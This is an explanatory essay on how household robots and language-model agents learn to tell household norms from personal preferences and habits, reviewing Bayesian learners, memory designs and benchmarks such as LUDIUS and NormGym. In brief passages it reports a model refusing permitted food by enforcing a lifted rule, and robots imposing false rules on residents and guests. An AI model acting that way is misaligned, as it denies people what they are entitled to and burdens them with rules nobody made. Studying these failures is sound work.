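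People make this kind of adjustment. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, described invented societies in which an authority caught someone doing something unfamiliar, such as "daxing", and punished them harshly, mildly or not at all. When the 358 participants in the first study knew only that the authority cared about justice, punishment led them to think daxing was wrong. When they heard that the authority didn't much care about justice, punishment changed their minds a little over half as much. If they already knew the act was harmless, they concluded the authority was unjust and biased against the offender.

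Radkani and colleagues explained these results with a single Bayesian model, in which observers infer the wrongness of the act and the authority's motives together. The model also did well in a second study of 535 people, who tended to learn more about an act when the punisher was the offender's ally than when the two were competitors. So if Chloe sends her best friend back to the mat, the robot should treat that as better evidence of a norm than if she sends back someone she dislikes.

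The same evidence can also make observers disagree more. In another experiment, people who initially thought daxing was harmful and people who thought it was harmless read about four harsh punishments in a row. They still disagreed about daxing afterwards, and now also disagreed about whether the authority was just. Likewise, a robot that strongly doubts that the household has a shoe rule could hear Ana enforce one all week and only become more confident that Ana is bossy. It would need evidence that bears on whether the household shares the rule but not on whether Ana is bossy, such as whether Chloe enforces the rule when Ana is out.

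Blame can also show what role the critic thinks someone has. Davis, Allen and colleagues (2025) found in *Inference from social evaluation* that people could infer from praise or blame what someone had done, what they were capable of and what their social role was. If Ana comes into a greasy kitchen where Ben and Chloe are sitting and complains only to Ben, the robot can guess that Ben cooked and that the rule about the hob applies to the cook.

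### Learning dozens of rules at once

The shoes example has three explanations for one regularity, but a home has hundreds of possible rules. Oldenburg and Tan, whose simulated orchard had no sanctions, gave their learner 68 candidate norms. Each candidate is a test that takes an agent's history of actions and returns 0 for compliance or 1 for a violation. All agents share the same norms, but each has its own reward function.

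A prohibition in this system consists of an action and a result that the action must not have. An obligation consists of a trigger, a required result and a deadline. For example, once more than 30% of the river is polluted, a cleaner has 20 steps to clean it. The hob rule in Ana and Ben's kitchen has the same form. Cooking is the trigger, a clean hob is the required result, and the deadline might be bedtime.

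After each step, the learner updates its belief in every candidate norm ν:

new P(ν) ∝ π(a | s, ν) × old P(ν)

This is Bayes' rule without the denominator, since ∝ means "is proportional to". The term π(a | s, ν) is the probability that the other agents would take their observed action *a* in situation *s* if ν were in force. The learner calculates it by planning as if it were those agents, with a penalty for breaking ν, and then applying the exponential formula from inverse reinforcement learning. The estimated probability of ν therefore rises when agents take a long detour to comply with it and falls when they violate it.

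With five real norms in force, the learner steadily found more of them, but it adopted false norms even faster. In the table, a norm counts as adopted if the learner assigned it a probability of at least 0.95. Recall is the share of real norms that the learner adopted, and precision is the share of adopted norms that were real.

| Steps watched | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
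| 150 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 225 | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| 300 | 0.32 | 0.83 |

The learner ended with roughly thirteen rules, about four of them real. Some of the others were the accidentally fulfilled prohibitions described earlier, where a state never occurred for other reasons and the learner inferred that it was forbidden.

The other cause was that many of the 68 candidates overlapped. The learner updated each norm separately, as if it were the only one in force, because comparing every possible combination of 68 norms would take far too long. Suppose a household robot considers two rules, "no shoes on the carpet" and "nothing dirty on the carpet", and gives each an independent prior of 10%. It then sees the family take muddy shoes off, which is 81 times as likely if at least one rule holds as it is if neither does. Updating the rules separately raises each to 90%, but updating them together raises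 each only to 50%, because one rule is enough to explain what happened and the evidence doesn't show which. A robot that updated them separately would treat both as established, although the chance that both hold is only 5%.

Oldenburg and Tan suggest that future learners could work out a probability for each norm separately, then combine these into probabilities for whole sets of norms. A household robot could also look for cases that break one of two overlapping rules but not the other, such as clean slippers, which would break only the first rule, or a muddy dog, which would break only the second.

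The method is fast because it assumes that everyone shares the same norms. The robot can pool its observations of Ana, Ben and Chloe to learn the same few rules, whereas it would have to learn each person's tastes separately. It also assumes that everyone else already knows the rules, so it doesn't have to work out what Chloe thinks Ben thinks they are.

The same assumption leads to mistakes in a home. The update depends on a fairly good estimate of what each person wants. If the robot doesn't know that Ana, Ben and Chloe all hate grit underfoot, it can only explain why they all stop at the mat by a shared norm. The update also can't represent a rule that only Ana follows. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) lists telling individual norms from a society's norms as a separate research question and suggests Bayesian updating as one approach. Because the learner assumes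 everybody knows the rules, it would also give a guest on a first visit as much weight as a resident of ten years.

Agents that all make this assumption can create norms by accident. In another of Oldenburg and Tan's experiments, three learners started with no norms and only each other to watch. Each tried out rules that it thought might exist, the others took this as evidence, and the group converged on a shared set of rules, many of which served no purpose. In a home, the robot might start lining up the shoes by size. Chloe copies it because she assumes that Ana asked for it, and the robot then counts her behaviour as evidence of a rule. To avoid this, the robot should exclude from its calculation any behaviour that people may have picked up from it.

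### Not knowing and being evenly split

A single probability can't show whether a robot has no evidence or evenly balanced evidence. Suppose the robot gives a 50% probability to a rule against hanging coats on the banister because Ana has objected ten times and Ben has said ten times that it's fine. It might also give 50% to a rule against putting coats on the spare bed, because nobody has ever done it.

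*Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts* (Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, 2017) uses Dempster-Shafer theory, which lets a learner leave some of its belief uncommitted. The paper gives each norm an interval [α, β], where α is the support for the norm and β is 1 minus the support against it. The centre of the interval is the best estimate, and its width shows how much evidence is missing. The interval is [0, 1] when the learner is completely ignorant and [1, 1] when it is completely certain that the norm applies.

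Each new piece of evidence pulls the two ends towards what it supports:

new α = p₁ × old α + p₂ × α from the new evidence

The upper end β follows the same formula, and the weights p₁ and p₂ add up to 1. Suppose the robot starts from [0, 1], takes each answer at face value, and gives it a weight of 0.1. A "yes" moves the interval to [0.1, 1], and a "no" then moves it to [0.09, 0.9]. After twenty answers that alternate between yes and no, it is about [0.42, 0.54]. The midpoint is still close to 0.5, but the interval is now narrow enough for the robot to tell that people disagree.

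The researchers ran the method on survey answers about what people may do in a library and a boardroom. In the library, 42% of participants thought that talking was allowed, and a simulated agent that always knew which room it was in ended with an interval of [0.27, 0.64] for talking. The agent had no data about drinking in the library, so its interval for drinking stayed at [0, 1]. The intervals' centres are 0.46 and 0.5, so a single number for each would have made them look almost the same.

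A second agent was unsure which room it was in when it was near the boardroom door, so it counted what it saw there towards both rooms. Its final interval for talking in the library was [0.57, 0.78], which is narrower than the first agent's and excludes the true value of 0.42. A robot that can't tell whether the porch counts as indoors could make the same mistake and become more confident as a result.

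The width matters most when the robot can still find out more. One question about the spare bed could settle the matter, whereas another about the banister would only confirm that Ana and Ben disagree. The width is less useful when a guest is holding out a coat and nobody is around to ask, because the robot has to put the coat somewhere.

A Bayesian robot could keep the same information by storing the number of answers it has had along with the probability. With Dempster-Shafer theory, the learner also needs no prior, which Sarathy and colleagues consider an advantage where priors are hard to justify. In a home, however, starting without a prior discards useful knowledge. For example, a robot that starts from [0, 1] on whether people may drink soup from the pan ignores what it could know about nearly every other family.

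The interval is also only as reliable as the evidence behind it. Sarathy and colleagues suggest treating a person who is quiet in a library as endorsing a norm of quiet. By that reasoning, each evening Ana takes her shoes off counts as another endorsement, so after thirty evenings the robot would have a narrow interval near 1 based on one person's behaviour. Counting only one endorsement per resident for each rule would prevent this.

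Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, ran the method on Pepper, a humanoid robot, in ten places on a university campus. In each place, Pepper asked up to three yes-or-no questions about what it was permitted to do. The first answer set the interval to [1, 1] or [0, 0]. When the experimenter said that talking quietly was not allowed in one library but was allowed in another, the interval went from [0, 0] to [0, 0.5]. The interval therefore represented complete certainty after one answer and less certainty after two, although it is meant to record how much evidence there is.

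### Language models as a source of priors

Oldenburg and Tan suggested in 2024 that a language model could supply a learner's priors over norms. The idea is more plausible now that *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) has reported that language models predict such norms better than individual people do. A robot could therefore ask a language model how many homes in the country where it works have a rule about shoes, and how many people take their shoes off without one.

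These two figures have opposite effects. Where nearly everyone takes their shoes off at home, a norm is more likely to begin with, but seeing Ben and Chloe do it is weaker evidence of one. A robot that raised its prior without adjusting the likelihoods would count the same custom twice. The robot also can't learn from a general estimate whether this family keeps the scissors in the kitchen drawer.

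A robot should let evidence from the household override its prior when the two conflict. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, reversed the rules in 11 episodes and changed the scoring to match, to test whether models succeed at household tasks by following the stated rules or by knowing what is customary. It reports that models sometimes adjusted to the reversed rules. But those models were given the rules in writing, and a robot usually has to infer them.

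Language models are much worse at this kind of inference. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested them in simulated cafés, shops and other places with a hidden, deliberately arbitrary norm, such as a particular shape of queue. A red cross marked anyone who broke the norm. After 200 steps of watching and taking part, the model had to finish new tasks in the same place without a violation. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3% of episodes and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose to 90.7% when it was told the norm, so its main difficulty was finding the norm rather than following it.

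The models learned most from being penalised themselves, less from seeing others penalised, and hardly anything from seeing others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol treated keeping a distance from members of other groups as a rule. It observed 173 unpunished violations of this supposed rule, but dropped it only when a penalty on its own move didn't fit. Since every violation in NormGym drew an immediate penalty, one unpunished violation should have been enough to rule it out. Even in a tactful family, where one silence is weak evidence against a norm (a likelihood ratio of 0.8), ten independent silences would cut the odds of the norm to about a tenth of their earlier value.

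In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) directly tested the distinction between a norm and a personal quirk. A newcomer discussed exam questions with two established agents, who shared their reasoning only if the newcomer's messages followed a hidden norm, such as including a certain symbol. Otherwise they replied "No response." The established agents also had their own habits, such as adding an invented word, that nobody enforced.

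The newcomers copied the quirks along with the norm, and those that followed the norm best also copied the most quirks. In one case, the system's written description of the norm listed the required symbol and three quirks as equally compulsory. Methods that took refusals into account copied somewhat less. When the researchers limited messages to 200 words and gave the established agents wasteful quirks, such as opening with a sonnet, the newcomers still copied them. They ran short of space and did worse at both answering the questions and following the norm. In Ana and Ben's home, a system like this might write down the shoes, the mug and the hall light as three house rules.

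Wynn and colleagues argue that such systems need a built-in assumption about what form a norm takes, and they want future systems to test whether a message would still have been met with silence if it had lacked a particular feature. The table for the shoes involves a similar test on a small scale, because the robot compares what it saw with what it would expect if there were no norm. A language model could suggest the explanations and estimate the likelihoods, and an ordinary program could do the multiplication and track who did what.

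The likelihoods would need checking, though, because *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) found that language models overestimate how often people act when they see someone break a norm. People most often do nothing. They tend to confront those they are close to, gossip about or avoid acquaintances, and leave strangers alone.

Suppose Ana would object to a guest wearing shoes indoors 20% of the time if there were a norm against it and 5% of the time if there weren't, but a language model estimates the first figure at 60%. The robot starts with a 50% probability that the norm exists, then sees five guests on separate days walk in with their shoes on while Ana says nothing. With the true figures, the probability falls to 30%. With the language model's estimate, it falls to about 1%, and the robot would drop the rule even if Ana had just been too polite to mention it. As soon as the robot has enough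 records of how Ana behaves towards guests, it should use those instead of such estimates.

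## How do today's language-model robots record whom a rule applies to?

Once the robot is fairly sure that shoes come off at the door, it has to store that conclusion and retrieve it when the bell rings. Most assistants built on language models keep short written notes rather than a table of explanations and probabilities like the one for the shoes. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which one program extracts statements from past conversations and adds them to a memory bank. When a request comes in, a search finds related statements, and a language model reads them with the request before answering. In a robot, the model may also receive camera images, and it answers with commands such as "pick up the mug".

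Such a memory stores "No shoes inside" and "Ana likes her mug on the windowsill" as lines of text. It keeps the shared norm distinct from the personal preference only if the wording of each note, or the part of the memory that holds it, records whom the note applies to.

### From a remark to an action

The table shows one way each note can go wrong at each step.

| Step | "No shoes inside" | "Ana likes her mug on the windowsill" |
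|---|---|---|
| Writing | Becomes "Ana prefers no shoes inside" | Becomes "Mugs go on the windowsill" |
| Storage | Goes into Ana's profile, which the robot doesn't open for Ben | Goes into the same profile, so the robot misses it when Ben wants the windowsill cleared |
| Retrieval | A search for "let the guest in" doesn't find it | A search for "put the mugs away" finds it, whoever owns the mugs |
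| Action | The robot treats the rule as Ana's taste | The robot moves Ben's mug too |

When Ana calls "No shoes inside!" to Chloe, the model that writes the notes could easily mistake the rule for a preference and record "Ana prefers no shoes inside", since Ana said it and these programs mostly look for facts about users. With the mug, the model could make the opposite mistake and record a personal preference as a general rule. CLIPR, for example, turned one participant's "Cold, always" into a general rule for serving drinks that left out whose preference it was.

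A system with several users also has to file each note as private or shared. *AIM* (2026), a memory design for groups of people and AI agents, includes written instructions for this. User preferences and settings are private, while other information is shared if someone has explicitly marked it that way or if it benefits everyone. A rule like "We take our shoes off here" arguably benefits everyone. But people seldom say that a rule is shared, and a model that has already recorded the rule as something "Ana prefers" will probably file it as private.

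Retrieval depends on how the search ranks notes. The team behind *LUDIUS*, the benchmark for household robots, built a memory whose search returns ten notes. Five are the closest in meaning to the query. The other five are the best of the rest after each gets a bonus for being recent:

bonus = 0.2 × e^(−d/0.5)

Here *d* is the note's age in days, counted back from the newest note. A note from the newest day gets 0.2, one from the day before 0.027, and one from four days before 0.00007. If Ana stated the shoe rule once in March, by April the note's ranking depends only on how close its meaning is to the request, and "let the guest in" is not close in meaning to "no shoes inside". The bonus makes sense for requests about the day's events, but a rule matters just as much when nobody has mentioned it for months.

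A model can be given the right note and still apply it to the wrong person or occasion. Xiang and colleagues test whether models avoid this mistake, an ability they call "contextual scope control". In their example, one user likes concise writing, but a report for that user's team still needs all the required detail. They found that four widely used memory benchmarks are poor tests for such mistakes. In 47% to 66% of cases, the search failed to find the necessary information and the answer was wrong. The search succeeded but the model still answered wrongly in only 6% to 14% of cases, so a high score on those benchmarks mostly shows that a system can find its notes.

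More detailed notes could prevent some of these errors. In *HabitusMem* (2026), each entry records how credible a preference is, where it applies, and whether the user has changed or withdrawn it. A household robot needs all of that, but these entries are beliefs about a user. To record the shoe rule, the memory would also need an entry about the household.

### Separate stores for separate people

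Another approach is to record whom a note applies to by where it is stored. Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *Who Remembers What?*, built a system called MIXUA with four stores, one for a particular user working with a particular agent, one for a user with any agent, one for an agent with any user, and one for everybody. A note may be shared only with user-agent pairs for whom it is valid and who can see it without learning something private about its source.

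The test of MIXUA used five invented users and seven AI agents on coding and spreadsheet tasks. After each task, the agent wrote a summary document. Each user had preferences about these documents, such as the file name and date format, and stated them only in the first of three rounds. The table gives the improvement in tasks passed over having no memory, and the share of preference checks that the agents still satisfied in later rounds.

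| Memory | Gain in tasks passed (points) | Preferences kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11% |
| One store per user-agent pair | 4.3 | 80% |
| One store per user | 8.8 | 37% |
| One store per agent | 5.1 | 12% |
| One store for everybody | 11.5 | 11% |
| One store for everybody, including private material | 13.2 | 15% |
| All four stores, with regular reviews | 16.3 | 89% |

The program that wrote notes for the single shared store could name a person in a note, as in "when working for Ana". Even when it could also read the private material, the agents followed only 15% of the preferences, so being able to name people in a shared store was not an adequate substitute for separate stores. When agents used another user's notes on new tasks, their pass rate barely changed, but they followed only 21% to 33% of the preferences.

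Other notes can also crowd out preferences. In a longer, eight-round test, agents with only a store per pair went from keeping 87% of preferences to 44%. The researchers think the preferences were competing with about 1,700 task notes for limited space in the prompt. Agents with all four stores still kept 76% in the last round. A robot that takes notes in a home for years will face the same problem, so it makes sense to reserve some space for household rules.

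With only one robot in the house, MIXUA's four scopes reduce to two, one person and everybody. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no scope for a group in between, such as a team with its own conventions. PerSim, the object-search method of Li and colleagues, has a similar gap between the individual and the whole population. Many rules in Ana and Ben's home fit neither scope. The phone rule applies to Chloe but rests on either parent's authority, the hob rule applies to whoever cooked, and some rules apply to residents but not guests.

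### Sharing the method but keeping the preference

ShareMem, the system in Hu, Zhao and colleagues' *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), divides notes by content instead. Agents share experience of how to do a task and which personal details to check, but each agent gets those details from the memory kept for the person it is serving. For example, a robot might learn from a shared note to check where a person keeps their mug before tidying up, and would then find "windowsill" in Ana's memory.

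The researchers compared ShareMem with a version in which agents could also look up other users' preferences. That version labelled each of these preferences with its source, treated it only as a hint, and reserved places for the current user's own preferences. All four language models scored lower with this version on MemoryCode, which tests whether a model remembers a user's coding instructions over many sessions. Gemma 4 fell from 57.6 to 50.1 out of 100 and Gemini 3 Flash from 69.0 to 63.0, while the other two fell by less than 2 points. Average success also fell for all four in a test of personal services such as deliveries and travel, though by only 0.2 points for Gemini. Labelling a preference as Ben's helps only if the model then doesn't apply it to other people.

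ShareMem suits Ana's mug better than the shoe rule. It instructs the model to replace the specific content of an experience with a blank that each user's memory fills in. For the shoe rule, this would probably produce a shared note to check each person's preference about shoes. Chloe's memory would then fill in "keeps them on", and ShareMem would have recorded the household's norm as three people's preferences.

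### Two users and one robot arm

*CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested user profiles on a physical robot arm. A profile holds one person's preferences and habits, along with photographs of their belongings, and a separate scene memory records where things are. With this separation, the robot could look for the family's scissors on Chloe's desk without concluding that they belong there.

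In one experiment, a user described a sandwich preference to the robot, which was later restarted and told only "Make me a sandwich". All 24 of its steps were correct. When the user had since changed the preference, 20 of 24 were correct. In another experiment, the robot packed items for activities such as running or commuting. It got 16 of 16 steps right with one user's profile in memory and 16 of 18 with two users' profiles. These results are encouraging, but with so few steps and only two people, they are weak evidence of how the robot would perform in a busy family.

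CarryOn's planner is also instructed to store lasting preferences and keep temporary requests only in the current conversation. Another program reviews the dialogue afterwards for anything the planner missed. If Ana says "Keep your shoes on today, the floor's wet", the robot should allow shoes that day without changing the stored rule. But the profile doesn't separate preferences from habits that a person doesn't endorse. A note that Ben leaves the hall light on would be stored with his real preferences, and the planner could leave the light on for him as if he wanted that.

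MIXUA, ShareMem and CarryOn all choose personal notes according to whom the robot is serving. This works for Ana's coffee preference, which the robot needs when it makes her coffee. But her wish to keep her mug on the windowsill matters most when the robot is serving someone else. If Ben asks it to clear the windowsill for his seedlings, it will check his notes and miss the one about the mug, which is in Ana's. Wang and colleagues count it as a leak in MIXUA if one user's preference turns up in another user's memory. That is sensible for strangers who share an online service, but people who share a home have to know some of each other's preferences to respect them. The memory therefore has to record separately whose wish a note describes, who must follow it, and who may see it.

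### Sixty rules and twelve conflicts

A robot could collect everyone's rules before it plans, instead of keeping people's notes apart. *MAP* (Lee, Choi and Mutlu, 2025) describes a system in which three users first write down their schedules and preferences. A planner based on a language model then receives a request, such as a list of care tasks for Monday. A second model, the rule manager, breaks the request into smaller questions about each person, and a third searches what the users wrote for the answers. The planner then proposes a schedule, explains how it settled any conflicts, and takes feedback.

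The researchers tested MAP in scenarios set in a workplace, a care home and a shared house with one thermostat, each with 60 rules and 12 conflicts. A single GPT-4 agent found only about half the rules, and in its worst scenario it resolved about 30% of the conflicts. MAP did much better in all three scenarios, partly because a planner can't resolve a conflict between rules it hasn't found. GPT-4 is an old model, so the size of MAP's advantage may differ with current models. Splitting a request into a question about each resident is still an easy precaution, provided there is also a question about the house as a whole.

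Most of the rules in MAP are individual wishes and appointments, and the scenarios specify how to settle clashes between them. The care robot goes through residents in alphabetical order, while the housemates discuss the temperature among themselves. Neither method fits every disagreement in Ana and Ben's home. If Ana wants the kitchen at 19 degrees and Ben wants 21, a compromise is reasonable. If Chloe wants to wear her trainers on the carpet and the household has a norm against it, letting her wear them for 20 minutes a day is not a fair compromise. The planner must identify which entry is the norm before it can rule out a compromise.

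### What counts as a routine

The labels in a robot's memory depend on what its designers expected people to say. *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* (2025) sorts personal knowledge into two groups. "Object semantics" covers what an object means to someone, including ownership ("my cup"), preference ("my favorite running gear") and personal history. "User patterns" covers routines, such as a remote-work setup, and preferred arrangements, such as a cosy dinner table. Both groups describe a single user, and neither provides a way to record that a rule covers several people or that the user would like to drop a routine.

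The study's simulated robots first rearranged objects with full instructions, then received vaguer versions of the same requests, which they could complete only by remembering the earlier instructions. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 95% to 85% when it needed one memory, and to 64% when it had to combine two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 94% to 64% with one memory and 33% with two. Models of that generation recalled what objects meant fairly well but had much more trouble recalling routines. They also tended to fall back on common sense. When asked for a user's "afternoon refresh setup", one robot correctly guessed a jug and a cup because they seemed suitable.

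Newer models are much better at remembering what a particular person wants. In *LUDIUS*, the best model from each of six developers averaged 87% on a skill called memory and personalization. The tasks differ, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

*LUDIUS* also defines a routine more strictly. The robot must observe something at least twice before treating it as a routine, and it fails an episode if it treats a single observation as a habit. In the benchmark's example, a resident says it's too early to sleep and asks if there is anything to drink. The robot should bring wine if the resident has had it after 10 p.m. on several days, but it should not assume the resident wants wine if it has seen this on only one evening.

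The rule prevents a robot from building a routine on one unusual night, but two observations can't show whether the person endorses what they do. Ben, for example, has left the hall light on far more than twice. The wine example is fairly safe because the resident asks for a drink first. If the robot poured a glass every night at ten without being asked, it might be supporting a habit the person is trying to break. A robot also shouldn't apply the two-observation rule to norms, since Ana needs to say "We take our shoes off here" only once.

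### *LUDIUS*: a week in a simulated home

*LUDIUS* is the most direct test so far of whether language-model robots respect household rules and preferences. It has 750 scored episodes and 210 unscored background episodes, split across six editions that each cover a simulated week. Three editions, with 150 scored episodes each, follow an older married couple, an engaged couple and two roommates. The other three have 100 each and focus on situations involving several people, safety, and the customs of a family celebrating Seollal, the Korean Lunar New Year.

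The model receives the robot's view of the home and what residents say, and it controls the robot through commands such as speaking, fetching and handing things over. Where possible, a program scores the outcome from the state of the home, for example by checking whether Margaret ends up holding her own blue bowl instead of Arthur's green one. A language model judges replies that need interpretation.

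The benchmark treats norms as household rules that apply to everyone who meets the stated conditions, and it keeps them in the robot's prompt throughout the week. Preferences come up in conversation, and the robot has to find them in its memory. In one example, the rules forbid speakers after 10 p.m. but allow a muted television with captions. When a resident asks for the news at 11:10 p.m., the robot should turn on the television without sound. It fails if it breaks the rule or simply refuses.

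The table gives the percentage of episodes passed by the leading closed models and by Kimi K3, the best model with openly available weights.

| Model | All episodes | Several people | Seollal customs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.5 | 77 | 85 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 82.0 | 71 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.3 | 71 | 82 |
| Grok 4.7 | 77.1 | 63 | 87 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.0 | 65 | 77 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 75.9 | 62 | 78 |
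| Kimi K3 | 69.3 | 56 | 72 |

Every model did worst in the edition about several people, partly because tracking what each person knows and wants is harder than recalling a fact. The same six models averaged 87% on memory but only 66% on theory of mind, the skill of working out what someone else believes. In one episode with the married couple, Margaret asks the robot to leave an open notebook where it is, and Arthur then asks the robot to pass it to him. To succeed, the robot must leave the notebook alone, explain why, and suggest an alternative, such as Arthur reading it where it lies. The robot should treat Ana's mug the same way when Ben wants the windowsill.

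The researchers reversed the household rules in 11 episodes from the Seollal edition. In one, the robot had to serve children before elders. Across seven models, there were 57 cases in which a model passed an episode under the original rules, and in 56 of them it also passed under the reversed rules. In the other case, Gemini ran out of calls because it kept searching its memory, which is no sign that it was following the usual custom. The test leaves out cases in which a model failed under the original rules, but it is good evidence that leading models will follow an unfamiliar household rule once they have it in writing.

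Exceptions are harder because they may be recorded in a different place from the rule. In one Seollal episode, Emma wants something filling before an exam. A household rule forbids seaweed soup before exams, and the family has been keeping some dishes for an ancestral ceremony. Grandma has since said that everyone may eat those dishes. Kimi K3 correctly avoided the soup but refused Emma the rice cakes because it still treated the ceremony food as off limits. Four of the leading models gave her the rice cakes. A robot that keeps its rules in the prompt and its conversations in memory has to check those conversations for exceptions before it enforces a rule.

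In another episode, Arthur is about to wash with a blue towel that Margaret wants to keep for guests, and the robot should tell him without being asked. GPT-6 Astra called it the guest towel, as if this were a settled fact about the house. Claude Fable 5.2 told him that Margaret likes to keep it for guests, presenting this as her preference. Both passed, because the scoring does not distinguish a household rule from one person's preference. If Arthur replied that he saw no reason to keep a towel for guests, the robot would need to know whether he was breaking a rule or disagreeing with his wife.

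The benchmark is also easier than a real home in one respect, because every model starts each episode with a history in which the robot has always behaved correctly. In a home, a robot that mistakenly wrote "Mugs go on the windowsill" on Monday would read that note on Tuesday.

### Following a rule and finding one

*LUDIUS* tests whether a robot can follow a stated rule. Two benchmarks from 2026, both set outside the home, test the separate ability to work out from behaviour and reactions that something is a rule.

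NormGym, the grid world in which Li and colleagues gave newcomers 200 steps to discover a hidden norm, tests something close to writing a note. The newcomer keeps a written description of what it thinks the norm is, then carries the final version into new tasks, where it cannot revise the description.

Norms with a narrower scope were especially hard for Claude Opus 5, the strongest model in that study. It succeeded in 69% of episodes when the norm restricted everyone's access in the same way, for example by closing one door to all, but in only 30% when the norm governed how agents shared doors, seats and space. Most of these sharing norms depended on which group an agent belonged to. The best human participants also did worse on the sharing norms, succeeding in 67% of episodes compared with 100% for norms that restricted everyone.

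Li and colleagues also tested whether a model would mistake a shared habit for a norm. They took the eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had handled perfectly and made all the other agents also do something unrelated that nobody enforced. The model still scored 100% on six of the eight norms, and it never named the extra behaviour as the norm. That is better than in *Reading the Room*, where newcomers copied their companions' quirks along with the norm. But the test used norms that the model had already mastered, and a red cross marked every violation, which is easier to see than Ana and Ben's disapproval.

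Jacniacki and Bilski (2026), in *SCENE*, used signals closer to those of a family. They put a language model into group chats with other language models that followed an unstated norm, such as answering bad news with a dark joke instead of sympathy. The others reacted when the newcomer broke the norm. After such a reaction, Claude Opus 4.7 apologised or changed its behaviour 84% of the time, and Mistral Medium 3.1 58%. Across the six models tested, direct criticism had this effect 80% of the time and mocking imitation 61%. A robot may miss the complaint if Ana looks at the carpet and says "Oh good, more mud".

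The models' default style also affected how well they followed norms. On average they complied with a norm of informal address 99% of the time but with a norm of formal address only 64% of the time. A household whose norms match a model's default style could therefore get the impression that the robot has learned them. After their first mistake, only Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly broke the norm less often if they had previously seen more examples of the norm.

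The table shows what each test gives the system and what it leaves to be worked out.

| Test | What the system receives | What it has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| *LUDIUS* | Written household rules, and preferences in earlier conversations | When a rule applies, and whose preference to use |
| MIXUA's test | Preferences that each user states once | Who and which agent they are for |
| ShareMem's tests | Records of earlier tasks and each user's requirements | Which experience carries over to someone else |
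| CarryOn's robot trials | Preferences from conversation | Which profile to use, and whether it is up to date |
| MAP's scenarios | Written rules from three users | Which rules conflict, and what to do about it |
| *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* | An explanation of a user's objects and routines | What a vague later request refers to |
| NormGym | Other agents' behaviour and visible penalties | What the norm is |
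| SCENE | A group chat and its members' reactions | What the norm is |

As of early December 2026, no published benchmark appears to put a robot in a home, let it watch and listen, and score whether it can tell a household norm from a preference and a habit. The household benchmarks provide the rules, while NormGym and SCENE hide the norm but don't test whether a system can recognize a pattern as one person's preference.

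The parts for such a test already exist. Researchers could simulate a week that includes the shoes, the mug and the hall light, giving the robot no written rules, only the family's ordinary remarks and reactions. They could then score how the robot treats a new guest. It should point the guest to the shoe rack, let the guest put a mug anywhere except in Ana's place, and ask Ben about the light.

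## What goes wrong when one is mistaken for another?

If the robot has the wrong label for the shoes, the mug or the hall light, it will treat a guest or the family wrongly. It can make six different mistakes, because it can mistake a norm, a preference or a habit for either of the other two.

| The robot takes | Household case | Who bears the cost | Does the mistake show? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A norm for a preference | Ana is out, so the robot tells a guest to keep their shoes on | The family, and the guest when Ben objects | Usually, once a resident sees the guest |
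| A norm for a habit | The robot makes dinner and leaves the hob greasy, because it thinks wiping it is only Ben's routine | Whoever cooks next | Yes, when they find the hob |
| A preference for a norm | The robot asks Ben and guests to keep their mugs on the windowsill, like Ana | Ben and the guests | Seldom, because guests go along with it |
| A preference for a habit | The robot puts Ana's mug in the cupboard, because it thinks she never chose the windowsill | Ana | Yes, she puts it back |
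| A habit for a norm | The robot reminds Chloe to leave the hall light on | Chloe, and whoever pays the bill | Seldom, because she assumes her parents want it |
| A habit for a preference | The robot turns the light on when Ben happens to switch it off | Ben | Seldom, because he doesn't notice |

People notice the mistakes that make the robot stop doing something they care about. The other three mistakes continue a pattern or spread it to more people, so nobody has an obvious reason to complain. They also tend to burden guests and teenagers, who are less likely than Ana to tell the robot that it is wrong.

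### How a false norm comes to look true

Suppose the robot assigns only a 10% probability to a norm that mugs belong on the windowsill, but asks Ben and Chloe to put theirs there just in case, and both do. If 5% of people elsewhere keep mugs on a windowsill, the agreement formula gives a likelihood ratio of (0.9/0.05)², or 324, and the probability of a norm rises to 97%. But Ben and Chloe would probably have done as the robot asked whether or not there was a norm, so the true ratio is about 1 and the probability should have stayed at 10%.

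The robot also loses the evidence that could correct its mistake. Once it keeps every mug on the windowsill, none are left on the table, so it never finds out that nobody would mind one there.

A robot can predict people's behaviour accurately and still mistake a habit or preference for a shared norm. In the berry game, Vinitsky and colleagues found that their agents' classifiers soon became good at predicting disapproval, partly because the agents were adjusting their behaviour to match the classifiers. The researchers describe a "bandwagon" effect, in which agents magnified weak patterns of punishment that had arisen by chance. If some agents happened to plant blue berries early on and punished those who planted nothing, the group could settle on blue. Likewise, a household robot could correctly predict every evening that the hall light will be on because its own reminders prompt people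 to turn it on.

People's reactions can make a habit look like a norm. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* argues that much norm enforcement is very simple, because people tend to like the familiar and feel uneasy about the unexpected, which makes them less friendly to whoever caused it. If the robot has kept the hall lit for six months, Chloe may frown the first time she finds it dark. She would be reacting to the surprise, but a robot that counts every frown as a sanction would take hers as evidence of a norm.

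A robot can also mistake one resident's tastes for house rules just because it spends more time with that person. Suppose Ana works from home and is around the robot for 60 hours a week, while Chloe is around it for 15. Each mentions a wish about the kitchen once in every ten hours she spends around the robot. If the robot treats anything it has heard five times as a rule, Ana's wish becomes a rule in six days, while Chloe's takes more than three weeks. By then, the robot may have spent two weeks asking Chloe to do things Ana's way. The remedy is again to count each resident only once.

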